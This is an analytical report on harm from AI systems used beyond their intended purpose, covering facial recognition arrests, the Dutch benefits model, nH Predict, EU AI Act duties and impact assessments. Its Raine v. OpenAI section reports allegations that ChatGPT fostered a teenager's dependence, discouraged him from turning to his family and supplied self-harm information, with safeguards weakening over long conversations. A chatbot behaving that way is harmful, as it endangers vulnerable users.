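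The software also contributed to the arrests. Seven of the eight people were Black, and some algorithms make more false matches for Black faces. A program that returns names for a half-hidden face also makes misuse more likely. Still, if police had treated the match as a lead, they would probably have cleared most of the eight before arresting anyone, so the main cause was the mismatch between the software's intended use and how police used it.

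The software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs. But Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post that no independent test has covered the way police usually use it, in which an officer with a poor image picks one candidate from a list.

The investigation also shows that frequency is hard to estimate from such cases. It found 75 departments that use facial recognition, of which 35 did not share records of arrests and 17 shared too little detail. The share of departments that made an arrest on a match alone is therefore between 20% (15 of 75), if none of those 52 did so, and 89% (67 of 75), if all of them did. This range does not measure the share of arrests that were wrong. By June 2026, the number of known wrongful arrests had risen to "over a dozen", according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone"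 AI facial recognition*. Police may have made more mistakes since the earlier count, or lawyers and reporters may have become better at finding them.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013, it used a model that gave applications a risk score, and staff reviewed those with high scores. The model had learned from earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. On paper, it was used to choose which files to check, the same use that the invented benefits office began with.

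The model's use stayed fairly close to its intended purpose. However, according to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), reviewers received no explanation of why it had given a family a high score. Parents under investigation could lose their payments and struggle to learn what they had done wrong.

The tax administration interpreted the law to mean that parents who failed to prove even a small part of their costs had to repay the whole allowance. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. Many families fell into severe debt as a result.

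*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee's report on the childcare benefits scandal, found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, the courts and parliament, which had passed the benefits law. The government resigned in January 2021.

In a separate investigation, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax administration had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator in the risk model, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the administration. These are official findings, unlike the allegations in the American lawsuits.

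A proper impact assessment might have led the administration to question the nationality indicator before using it. The authority found that the administration had waited more than a year before asking its data protection officer for advice on the risks of a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which suggests how it treated such assessments at the time.

The Dutch case is a poor example of harm caused solely by a mismatch between a model's intended purpose and its use. The nationality indicator was a design fault that made the model discriminatory even when staff used it as planned. The repayment rule was a policy fault, and it would still have ruined a family over a missing receipt if the model had not included nationality. Investigators also suspected some families without using the model, because they had targeted the families' childcare agency. The number of victims of the scandal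 is therefore not the number of people harmed by the model.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Older Americans who leave hospital often need weeks of nursing home care before they can live safely at home. nH Predict, a tool from the company naviHealth, estimates how long this care will last by comparing a patient with earlier patients. UnitedHealth, the insurer that owns naviHealth, has described the tool as a guide to help families and care providers plan. It says it does not use the tool to decide coverage and that its decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people.

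The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the insurer stopped paying when the predicted time ran out and overrode the patients' own doctors. If this is true, a forecast meant for planning became a reason to stop payments, a mismatch similar to the one in the benefits office.

In 2023, the journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT that managers had pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. Such a target would explain how the software could be used outside its intended purpose without anyone changing it. Employees might formally make each decision and still have little freedom to depart from the prediction.

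The families' claims included breach of contract. UnitedHealth had told customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, and the families allege that it did not do what it had written. In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, because it could examine whether the company had kept its own promises without first deciding what Medicare law required. The court did not decide whether UnitedHealth had used the tool as the families allege.

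*Refusal of Recovery*, the 2024 report of a separate inquiry by a US Senate subcommittee, found that UnitedHealth refused requests for care after hospital far more often in 2022 than in 2020, while the company was automating more of its reviews. This partly supports the families' account, but the figures do not separate the effect of nH Predict from other possible causes of the rise.

The families also argue that the tool must be very inaccurate because patients who appeal usually win, but this is weak evidence. Few patients appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases, so their success rate could be much higher than the error rate among all refusals. On the other hand, some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal. A useful assessment would follow a random sample of patients after their cover ended and record how many got worse or went back to hospital. Comparing predicted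 stays with actual stays would not be enough, because patients may leave on the predicted day because their cover stops then, which would make the prediction look correct.

If UnitedHealth did what the families allege, the main cause was a mismatch between the model's intended purpose and its use. However, a staff target that treated an average as a limit would be bad policy with any forecast.

### Raine v. OpenAI

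OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant for writing, studying and much else, so a dispute about its unintended use cannot start from a single intended use. Its terms of use required people under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it at length about his distress. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his dependence on it, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. They blame the product's design choices, and in an amended complaint they accuse OpenAI of weakening its safeguards to keep users engaged.

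OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that it had caused his death. If any cause could be attributed, it pointed to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company said he had broken its terms and evaded its safeguards, had been at risk before he used the product, and had repeatedly been urged by the chatbot to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT as it was designed to work.

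The lawsuit includes claims for a defective product, negligence and wrongful death. For the product claims, the word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's list matters more than "unintended". American product law generally requires a maker to guard against uses it can foresee, which may include uses it forbids. Teenagers use chatbots and sometimes tell them about their troubles, which would be hard to call unforeseeable. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have foreseen the particular ways he got around its safeguards. The filings set out each side's claims and are not findings about what caused his death.

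If the parents are right, a bad design caused the harm during fairly ordinary use, and OpenAI's claim of unintended use is mostly a legal defence. OpenAI says the user deliberately used the product in ways it did not permit. Both accounts could be partly true, since a user can break the rules of a product that is also unsafe.

OpenAI had tested its models before releasing them. On the day the lawsuit became known, the company publicly acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. A test made up of single questions would not reveal that weakness. To find it, testers would have to hold conversations as long as those a lonely teenager might have over several months.

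## What the law requires when the use of a system changes

Most duties in the EU AI Act depend on the intended purpose that the provider has described. An organisation that uses a system for a different purpose can therefore break the Act, or take on a different legal role, without changing the software. Other laws depend on other facts, such as why an office collected its data or which applicants an employer rejected. Some of these laws already apply, while the Act's high-risk duties are on hold.

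### From classification to instructions

Under Article 6 of the Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already subjects to an outside check. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose falls within Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas that include employment, public benefits and law enforcement. The provider has to determine whether the system is high-risk before selling it or putting it into service. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not change whether a purpose is on the list, so a hiring tool stays on it even if a person approves each rejection.

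Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for a high-risk system to state its intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which it could endanger people's rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups, as FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

Under Article 26(1), deployers must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions for use. Keeping the manual on file would not be enough. The benefits office might, for example, keep the score out of the payment software so that nobody can suspend a claimant's payments by setting a score threshold. Fines for breaching this duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, although each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies.

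What Article 26(1) requires depends on how precisely the provider wrote the instructions. If the instructions limit the score to choosing files for review, an office that uses it to suspend payments is plainly not following them. If they mention only "risk scoring for claims", the office can argue that it is following them.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

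Suppose an employer buys a chatbot to answer staff questions about holidays, then starts using it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is an Annex III use, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The employer must then manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, show that the training data were suitable and complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Few employers could do this for a model that someone else trained.

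The benefits office is a harder case because the score it bought was already high-risk, so the rule about turning an ordinary system to a high-risk use does not apply. The office becomes a provider only if suspending payments counts as a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change to a system that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose assessed. The office changed its procedures but not the software, so it may not meet this definition. Recital 128 treats a high-risk system as new when its intended purpose changes, which suggests that a new use is enough, but recitals only guide interpretation. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Either way, the office would still have to follow the instructions as a deployer.

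Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, the original provider must give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to make breaches punishable, and the final text does so.

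However, the original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception is large because a careful company can put that statement in every contract. The employer with the chatbot would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the information it needs to carry them out. It would probably have to stop ranking applicants, which may be what lawmakers wanted, but an employer that has not noticed its change of role will continue.

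### Why a disclaimer may fail

Under the Commission's draft, a provider of a general-purpose system cannot avoid the high-risk category just by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Its other material, including contracts and the usage policy, must describe the same limits clearly and concretely. Otherwise the intended purpose will include high-risk uses, particularly feasible and reasonably foreseeable ones.

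For example, a company's terms might forbid using its assistant for hiring decisions while a video on its website shows a recruiter asking the assistant to rank five CVs. The disclaimer in those terms would probably be ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the draft may set a standard that is hard to meet, because many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

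Whether the disclaimer holds also determines who has the provider's duties. If it fails, the assistant was high-risk from the start, the company that sold it is responsible as provider, and an employer that ranks applicants with it is an ordinary deployer. If it holds, the same employer has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider. An employer may therefore have to study the seller's advertising to find out whether it is a deployer or a provider.

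The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. It later extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version appears to have come out by early December.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls within Annex III if the system does not materially influence decisions. It has to meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission's draft illustrates:

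- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves finished human work, for instance by pointing out contradictions in a decision that an official has already written.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's marking.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that bear on a benefit claim.

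A system that profiles people can never qualify. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or economic situation. The benefits score very likely does this. Even if it did not, it would probably go beyond a narrow procedural task, as the draft says of systems that score or rank their input.

The high-risk duties of providers and deployers do not apply to an exempt system. The provider does not have to write Article 13 instructions for it, and Article 26(1) does not require the deployer to follow them. Wrongly exempting a system therefore removes the rules that might have stopped a later change of use.

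FRA objects that a task can be "preparatory" and still shape the decision. Its example is software that assesses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish their country of origin. An official makes the decision later, but if the software is wrong and nobody corrects it, a person who needs protection may not get it. The official may have little reason to doubt the result, since few can judge a dialect themselves.

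FRA's interviews, which ran from summer 2024 to early 2025, suggest that providers and deployers could easily misapply the exemption. People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. One interviewee considered a system low-risk because other measures had removed the dangers, and another because the system processed no personal data, though neither is a test in the Act. Several relied on a person being able to override the output. One interviewee, whose system helps assess social insurance claims, admitted that the person might just press the button and accept the suggestion, which would make it "in a sense, an AI decision".

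The Commission's draft answers much of this objection on paper. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does not count as preparatory, so the asylum software should not qualify for the exemption. A provider also cannot split a product into small modules and exempt each one, because modules are assessed together if their joint output influences a decision. The draft came after FRA's interviews, so some interviewees might now answer differently.

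But providers still assess for themselves whether their systems are exempt. They must document their reasoning and register exempt systems in an EU database, and the authorities can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), lawmakers kept the registration requirement, which the Commission had wanted to drop. The Omnibus did shorten what providers must enter. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control, which include the area of FRA's example, are not public, so outsiders are least able to check the exemption there.

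### The postponement

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The rules will apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. If one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the new date, the provider can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements.

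This concession makes sense if risk comes from a system's design, but it fits badly when only the use changes. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system in 2027 and in 2029 starts using the scores to cut existing customers' overdrafts. The Omnibus does not settle whether the high-risk duties would then apply. On its wording, the bank could argue that they still do not, because the design has not changed. A regulator might answer that a new purpose makes it a new system, as Recital 128 suggests.

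The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards, national authorities that in many cases were not yet in place, and higher compliance costs than expected. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If the duties had applied in August, companies would have had to guess what the authorities would accept, and small companies are the least able to absorb the cost of a wrong guess.

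Critics of the delay disagree about what is wrong with it. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the delay postpones the Act's faults without fixing them. A provider that lacked a standard in 2026 may still lack one in 2027. A January 2026 article on Verfassungsblog instead criticises the Omnibus as part of a deregulation agenda more concerned with the burden on companies than with the people AI may harm. FRA had warned that changes to the Act should not weaken fundamental rights, and urged organisations to prepare regardless of the date.

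The case for some delay is strong, because a duty protects few people if nobody knows how to perform it. It is weaker for Article 26(1), since an office can follow a system's instructions without a European standard. Lawmakers could have let the duty to follow instructions apply on time wherever a provider had supplied them.

### Laws that already apply

Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data are, and the possible consequences for the people concerned.

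The last of these is especially useful for the benefits office, where the change was in the consequences for claimants. Purpose limitation can therefore cover a change that a check on the model would miss. Its protection is limited, though, because a statute can authorise a new purpose, and legislatures often give benefits offices wide powers to investigate errors and fraud.

The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes such a decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly", even if the lender takes the final step. This resembles FRA's point about preparatory tools, but the court looked at how people used the score. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* describes a separate Commission proposal of November 2025 that would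 amend the GDPR.

Discrimination law is mainly concerned with how an organisation treats people, so an employer can be liable even if it followed the instructions for a system. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which sells hiring software. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

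Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, unlike a spreadsheet that an employer fills with its own criteria. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they show that American law may hold a vendor responsible for a decision the vendor attributes to its customer.

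In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a high-impact system that lacks these safeguards unless a senior official grants a waiver.

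The memorandum classifies a system by what the agency does with the output. If the benefits office were a US federal agency, its score might not count as high-impact while it only put files in order, but it almost certainly would once it triggered suspensions. The office could not use a vague brochure as an excuse. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, and an administration can replace it without Congress's approval.

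In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. As passed, it required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses", and to tell deployers about known harmful or inappropriate uses. Deployers had a similar duty of care. After a substantial modification to the system, their impact assessment also had to disclose how far their use had departed from what the developer intended. Most laws address this mismatch less directly.

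In 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers also considered replacing it with a narrower one. The 2024 text is therefore useful as an example of how a law can address the use of a system outside its intended purpose, but it is a less reliable guide to what a company in Colorado must do today.

### Who should answer for an unplanned use

These laws divide responsibility differently, partly because the provider knows the model and the deployer knows the setting.

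The best argument for holding the provider responsible is that it can prevent the same mistake for every deployer. It knows where the model fails, decides what the screen shows and profits from every sale. Many deployers are small and cannot inspect what they buy. Their staff may not understand the system's limits either. The Omnibus softened the duty to train them, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. A provider that escapes responsibility also has a reason to advertise broadly and put the limits in small print.

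The best argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it chose to change how the system is used. The provider may never learn that an office has begun using the system to suspend payments, and usually cannot stop it. If providers were liable for everything their customers might do, they would charge for that risk or refuse to sell to public bodies, which would also affect offices that use the system carefully. A deployer that could pass the blame to its supplier would also have less reason to ask whether its new use is safe.

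The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed settling such disputes by putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 500 offices use the benefits score. The company could spend €200,000 redesigning the screen to show a list of files for review instead of a number for each claimant, which would make automatic suspensions difficult. If each office built its own barrier for €5,000, the total would be €2.5 million. The company should therefore act against a misuse that many customers will predictably try.

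Suppose that one office sends its scores to the housing department, which uses them to choose tenants. The office could have avoided the harm at no cost by not sending them, whereas the company would have had to imagine and block many unlikely uses. The figures are invented, but they show why foreseeability is a sensible dividing line. Its weakness is that the two sides will disagree about what the company should have foreseen.

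Providers and deployers can share responsibility. Recital 85 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* reproduces, calls for "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain" where general-purpose systems are involved. The Omnibus divides responsibility in its new ban on AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks it by using a system to make such images, whatever the provider did.

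A similar rule would suit the benefits score. The company would be responsible for failing to guard against suspensions it could foresee, and the office would be responsible for carrying them out. The company would also be able to foresee more over time. Once several offices have asked its support desk how to suspend claimants in bulk, it should expect offices to do so.

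## How impact assessments are meant to find a mismatch before deployment

The AI Act's main tool for noticing a harmful change of use in advance is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which some deployers must complete before they first use a high-risk system. If the use they describe differs from the one in the provider's instructions, someone has a chance to change the plan before anyone is harmed.

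### Who must make the assessment

The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out the duty, which covers two sets of deployers. The first set, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, must assess any system on the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those for critical infrastructure such as water supply and road traffic. The Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of areas where private organisations may provide public services. The second set is any deployer, public or private, that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

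A private company that ranks job applicants normally falls outside both sets, although hiring is on the same list. A hospital does too if its system is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

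### The six elements and the draft template

Article 27 requires the deployer to set out six things:

- (a) its own processes in which it will use the system "in line with its intended purpose"
- (b) how long and how often it plans to use the system
- (c) the kinds of people and groups that this use is likely to affect
- (d) the specific harms those people could suffer, taking into account what the provider's instructions say
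- (e) how staff will oversee the system
- (f) what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

Element (f) covers what happens after something has gone wrong. Article 27 does not require the deployer to reduce a risk beforehand, or to drop the plan if the risk is very high. An office could in principle report that its AI system poses a grave danger to claimants, describe its complaints desk and deploy the system anyway, although data protection or administrative law might still stop it.

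After finishing the assessment, the deployer sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It does not need the authority's approval. A deployer may be excused from notifying if an authority has allowed early use of the system for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

The duty applies to the first use of a system, and "in similar cases" the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has made. This saves work, but the deployer decides which cases are similar. If two benefits offices use the same software for the same kind of claimants but only one suspends payments, the other's assessment will leave out the most serious harm, even though the offices look alike.

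On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to fill in. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of the six elements. The Commission's AI Office drafted them with input from FRA. An explanatory notice covers which deployers must make an assessment, when they must make it, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and also plans an online version of the questionnaire.

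The AI Office asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft template on one of their own systems. The trial should show whether the questions are clear, but probably not how often assessors using the template miss a mismatch, since nobody knows beforehand which of the volunteers' systems have one. The AI Office could measure this by giving twenty assessors the same invented file containing a deliberate mismatch and counting how many notice it.

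Many of these deployers must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Under the Act's original text, the FRIA was meant to complement that assessment. Since July 2026, under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, deployers can cross-refer to the data protection assessment in the FRIA or copy in the relevant parts.

A data protection assessment can cover points that Article 27 does not list. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from a Catalan network of data protection officers, has a part on whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, for example. But copying from an earlier assessment can carry an outdated description into the new one. If the benefits office wrote its data protection assessment when it only wanted to rank files, a cross-reference will repeat that purpose after the plan has changed.

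### The benefits office fills in the form

In the invented case, the benefits office began to suspend payments some months after it bought the score. There was no mismatch before first use, so an assessment at that point would not have found one unless someone had asked what the office would do when a backlog built up. The Act requires deployers to update an assessment when anything it describes changes, but an update can only come after first use.

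Suppose instead that a second office, with 50,000 claimants, buys the same score and plans to suspend payments from the first day. The table shows two ways its staff could complete the assessment.

| Element | Answer taken from the provider's instructions | Answer taken from the office's own procedures |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Processes | The score helps staff choose which files to review first. | The payment software suspends everyone above a threshold until they prove they are entitled. |
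| (b) Time and frequency | Staff run the score once a year. | Staff run the score once a year, and each suspension lasts until a reviewer is free. |
| (c) People | Claimants whose files may contain a mistake | Claimants and their children, especially those with irregular earnings or few documents |
| (d) Harms | An unnecessary review | Missed rent, debt, eviction |
| (e) Oversight | A reviewer checks the file before anyone changes a payment. | A reviewer checks the file after the payment has stopped. |
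| (f) Response | Staff correct the file. | Staff repay the arrears, make emergency payments and hear urgent appeals. |

The answer to element (a) in the right-hand column should reveal the mismatch, because the company tested the score for choosing files while payments continue, and here the payments stop. The answer to element (e) could also reveal it, because the review now comes after the decision it was supposed to inform.

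The office can also work out how bad the result would be. With the error rates used earlier, and mistakes in 2% of files, the score flags 114 claimants in every 1,000, and 98 of them have correct files. For 50,000 claimants, that means 5,700 suspensions, of which 4,900 are unjustified. If the reviewers can check 200 files a week, they need

5,700 / 200 = 28.5 weeks

to get through them all. The last family waits more than six months and the average wait is about 14 weeks, so families with correct files would go without their money for a combined total of roughly 70,000 weeks. If the office only ranked files, the queue would be just as long, but nobody in it would lose any income.

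The calculation needs the score's error rates, an estimate of the base rate and the number of files that staff can review. The provider may supply the error rates. The number of files staff can review determines whether support is interrupted briefly or for half a year. The provider is unlikely to know that number, so an assessment based only on the provider's instructions would leave it out.

An assessor can easily answer element (c) too coarsely. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines the FRIA with particular attention to intersectionality, the way several disadvantages can combine in one person. Suppose that 1,000 claimants with correct files include 200 recent migrants and 200 single mothers, and that 40 people belong to both groups. The score wrongly flags 16 of those 40, and 8 of the other 160 in each group. The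 false positive rate is then 12% for migrants and 12% for single mothers, close to the 10% rate for everyone else. An assessor who lists the two groups separately would miss the 40% rate among migrant single mothers.

### Whether the wording hides the mismatch

Element (a) may lead assessors to miss uses outside the system's intended purpose. It covers the processes in which the deployer will use the system "in line with its intended purpose", but does not prompt assessors to look for other uses. An assessor could therefore describe only the processes that fit that purpose, or assume that all of them do.

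The other elements don't make up for this. Elements (d) and (e) refer the deployer back to the provider's information, and none of the six mentions misuse. Article 9 of the Act does require the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose. The provider must therefore anticipate how an office might depart from that purpose, but the office has no express duty to consider whether it is doing so.

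Defenders of the wording can reply that the deployer must describe its own processes and the people affected in its own setting, so the second office could not honestly fill in element (a) without admitting that payments stop. They can add that an office that departs from the intended purpose breaches its duty to follow the instructions and may take on a provider's duties. In their view, the FRIA need not cover unintended uses because other articles do.

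The first reply is right about what the law demands, but the assessment it describes works only if the person filling in the form knows where the intended purpose ends. If the instructions are vague, the office may describe the suspensions in full without anyone noticing a mismatch. The description would still be useful as a record of the harms.

The second reply is weaker because those other duties help only after somebody has noticed a departure from the instructions. An office that believes it is following the instructions has no reason to look up what happens if it isn't.

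Recital 96 points towards a better practice because it tells deployers to consider all relevant information, not only the instructions. The final template could go further by requiring deployers to state, side by side, what the provider says the output is for and what will happen to a person in this office because of it. For the second office, the answers would be "staff review the file sooner" and "the payment stops".

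### How other methods bring the actual use into view

ISO/IEC 42005, a guidance standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2025, addresses departures from a system's purpose most directly. It advises organisations to document unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. Under this advice, the second office would have to list the suspensions either as an intended use, which a reader could compare with the company's instructions, or as an unintended use, which would contradict the office's own plan.

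The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Under the "Map" function, an organisation documents a system's intended purposes, the settings where it expects to deploy the system, the assumptions behind both, and how people may use and oversee the output. It also estimates likely impacts based on past uses of similar systems and public reports of incidents. The benefits office could have learned from the Dutch childcare scandal this way, even if its supplier had never mentioned it. The organisation is then supposed to use the results in deciding whether to go ahead at all, a step missing from Article 27.

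HUDERIA, which a committee of the Council of Europe adopted in November 2024, is a method for assessing the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessor starts with an analysis of context, looking for risk factors in the system's application, its design and development, and its deployment. The same analysis therefore covers what the developers built and what the deployer plans. The assessor still has to compare the two, so a team that fills in each part separately could miss a mismatch.

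To complete Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a federal department that wants to automate all or part of a decision about someone answers a long questionnaire. The questions include what the system will decide, whether it replaces human judgment, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The answers produce a score that places the project at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. Suspending income support should score well above ranking files. But because the assessment focuses mainly on the decision rather than the supplier's purpose, it could correctly place the second office's project at a high level without revealing that the company had never tested its own score for use in suspensions.

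Of these four, only the Canadian assessment is compulsory, and only for federal departments. An organisation that chooses to follow ISO/IEC 42005, HUDERIA or the NIST framework probably cares about the problem already.

The ISO and NIST methods seem better than Article 27 for spotting a mismatch, since both have the assessor consider the intended purpose and the expected use separately. The Canadian method is better for showing how a decision affects people. A deployer could draw on all of these methods when completing the EU's template, because Article 27 does not forbid a fuller answer.

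### Rating the harm to each right

An assessor who notices that payments will stop still has to judge how serious the harm is, and Article 27 provides no scale for this. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed one. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the main elements of a model template. He also led the working group that produced a version for Catalonia, according to APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority.

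Mantelero sets out the latest version of the method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (May 2026), which he wrote for the European Commission's research ethics team. Its advice is for scientists applying for EU research money and the experts who review their projects. The document "does not constitute official EU guidance", but Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the Act, and a benefits office could use it.

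An impact assessment starts with planning and scoping, in which the team describes the system and its setting and lists the rights it could affect. This list should be long at first. Lasek-Markey and Hogan argue that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies, and Mantelero's annex gives examples under 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

As Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains, the team then rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high risk. It considers four questions:

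- How probable is the harm?
- How many people could it reach?
- How grave would it be?
- How hard would it be to put right?

The first two questions determine the likelihood of harm and the last two its severity. Likelihood and severity together give the level of risk. The team then chooses measures to reduce the risk and rates the risk to the right again.

For the second office, the risk to the right to social assistance would be serious on all four questions. Most flags are wrong, they affect thousands of families, and the loss of income is grave. The office can repay the arrears but can't undo an eviction. A fair assessor would rate the risk as very high. The best way to reduce the harm here is to remove the mismatch by using the score as the company tested it, which means continuing to pay people until a reviewer has checked their files. The rating could then fall to low.

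Mantelero does not give numbers to the ratings or average them across rights. Suppose plan A carries a very high risk for social assistance and a low risk for three other rights, while plan B carries a medium risk for all four. An office that numbers the levels from 1 to 4 would get these averages:

Plan A: (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75

Plan B: (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2

Plan A seems safer, although it could leave families without food. Which plan seems safer also depends on how the office numbers the levels. If it uses 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, plan A gets 2.75 and plan B still gets 2, so B seems safer. Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, and there is no way to tell from the ratings which set is correct. The average also lets strong privacy protection offset a lost income, even though that protection would mean little to the person who lost the income.

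Mantelero also objects to relying on a data protection assessment alone. GDPR assessments should already consider other rights, but he found that in practice "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited". His finding is a reason for caution about the new permission to cross-refer, because a data protection officer may have concentrated on who can see the score without giving much thought to who will lose their home.

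#### What the ratings leave to judgment

Separate ratings avoid false arithmetic, but they do not make the assessor's judgment more reliable. At the second office, a claimant's chance of a wrongful suspension is just under 10%, while 86% of suspensions (98 out of 114) are wrongful. Either figure is a valid answer to the question "How probable is the harm?", so an assessor who wants a low rating can honestly choose the first.

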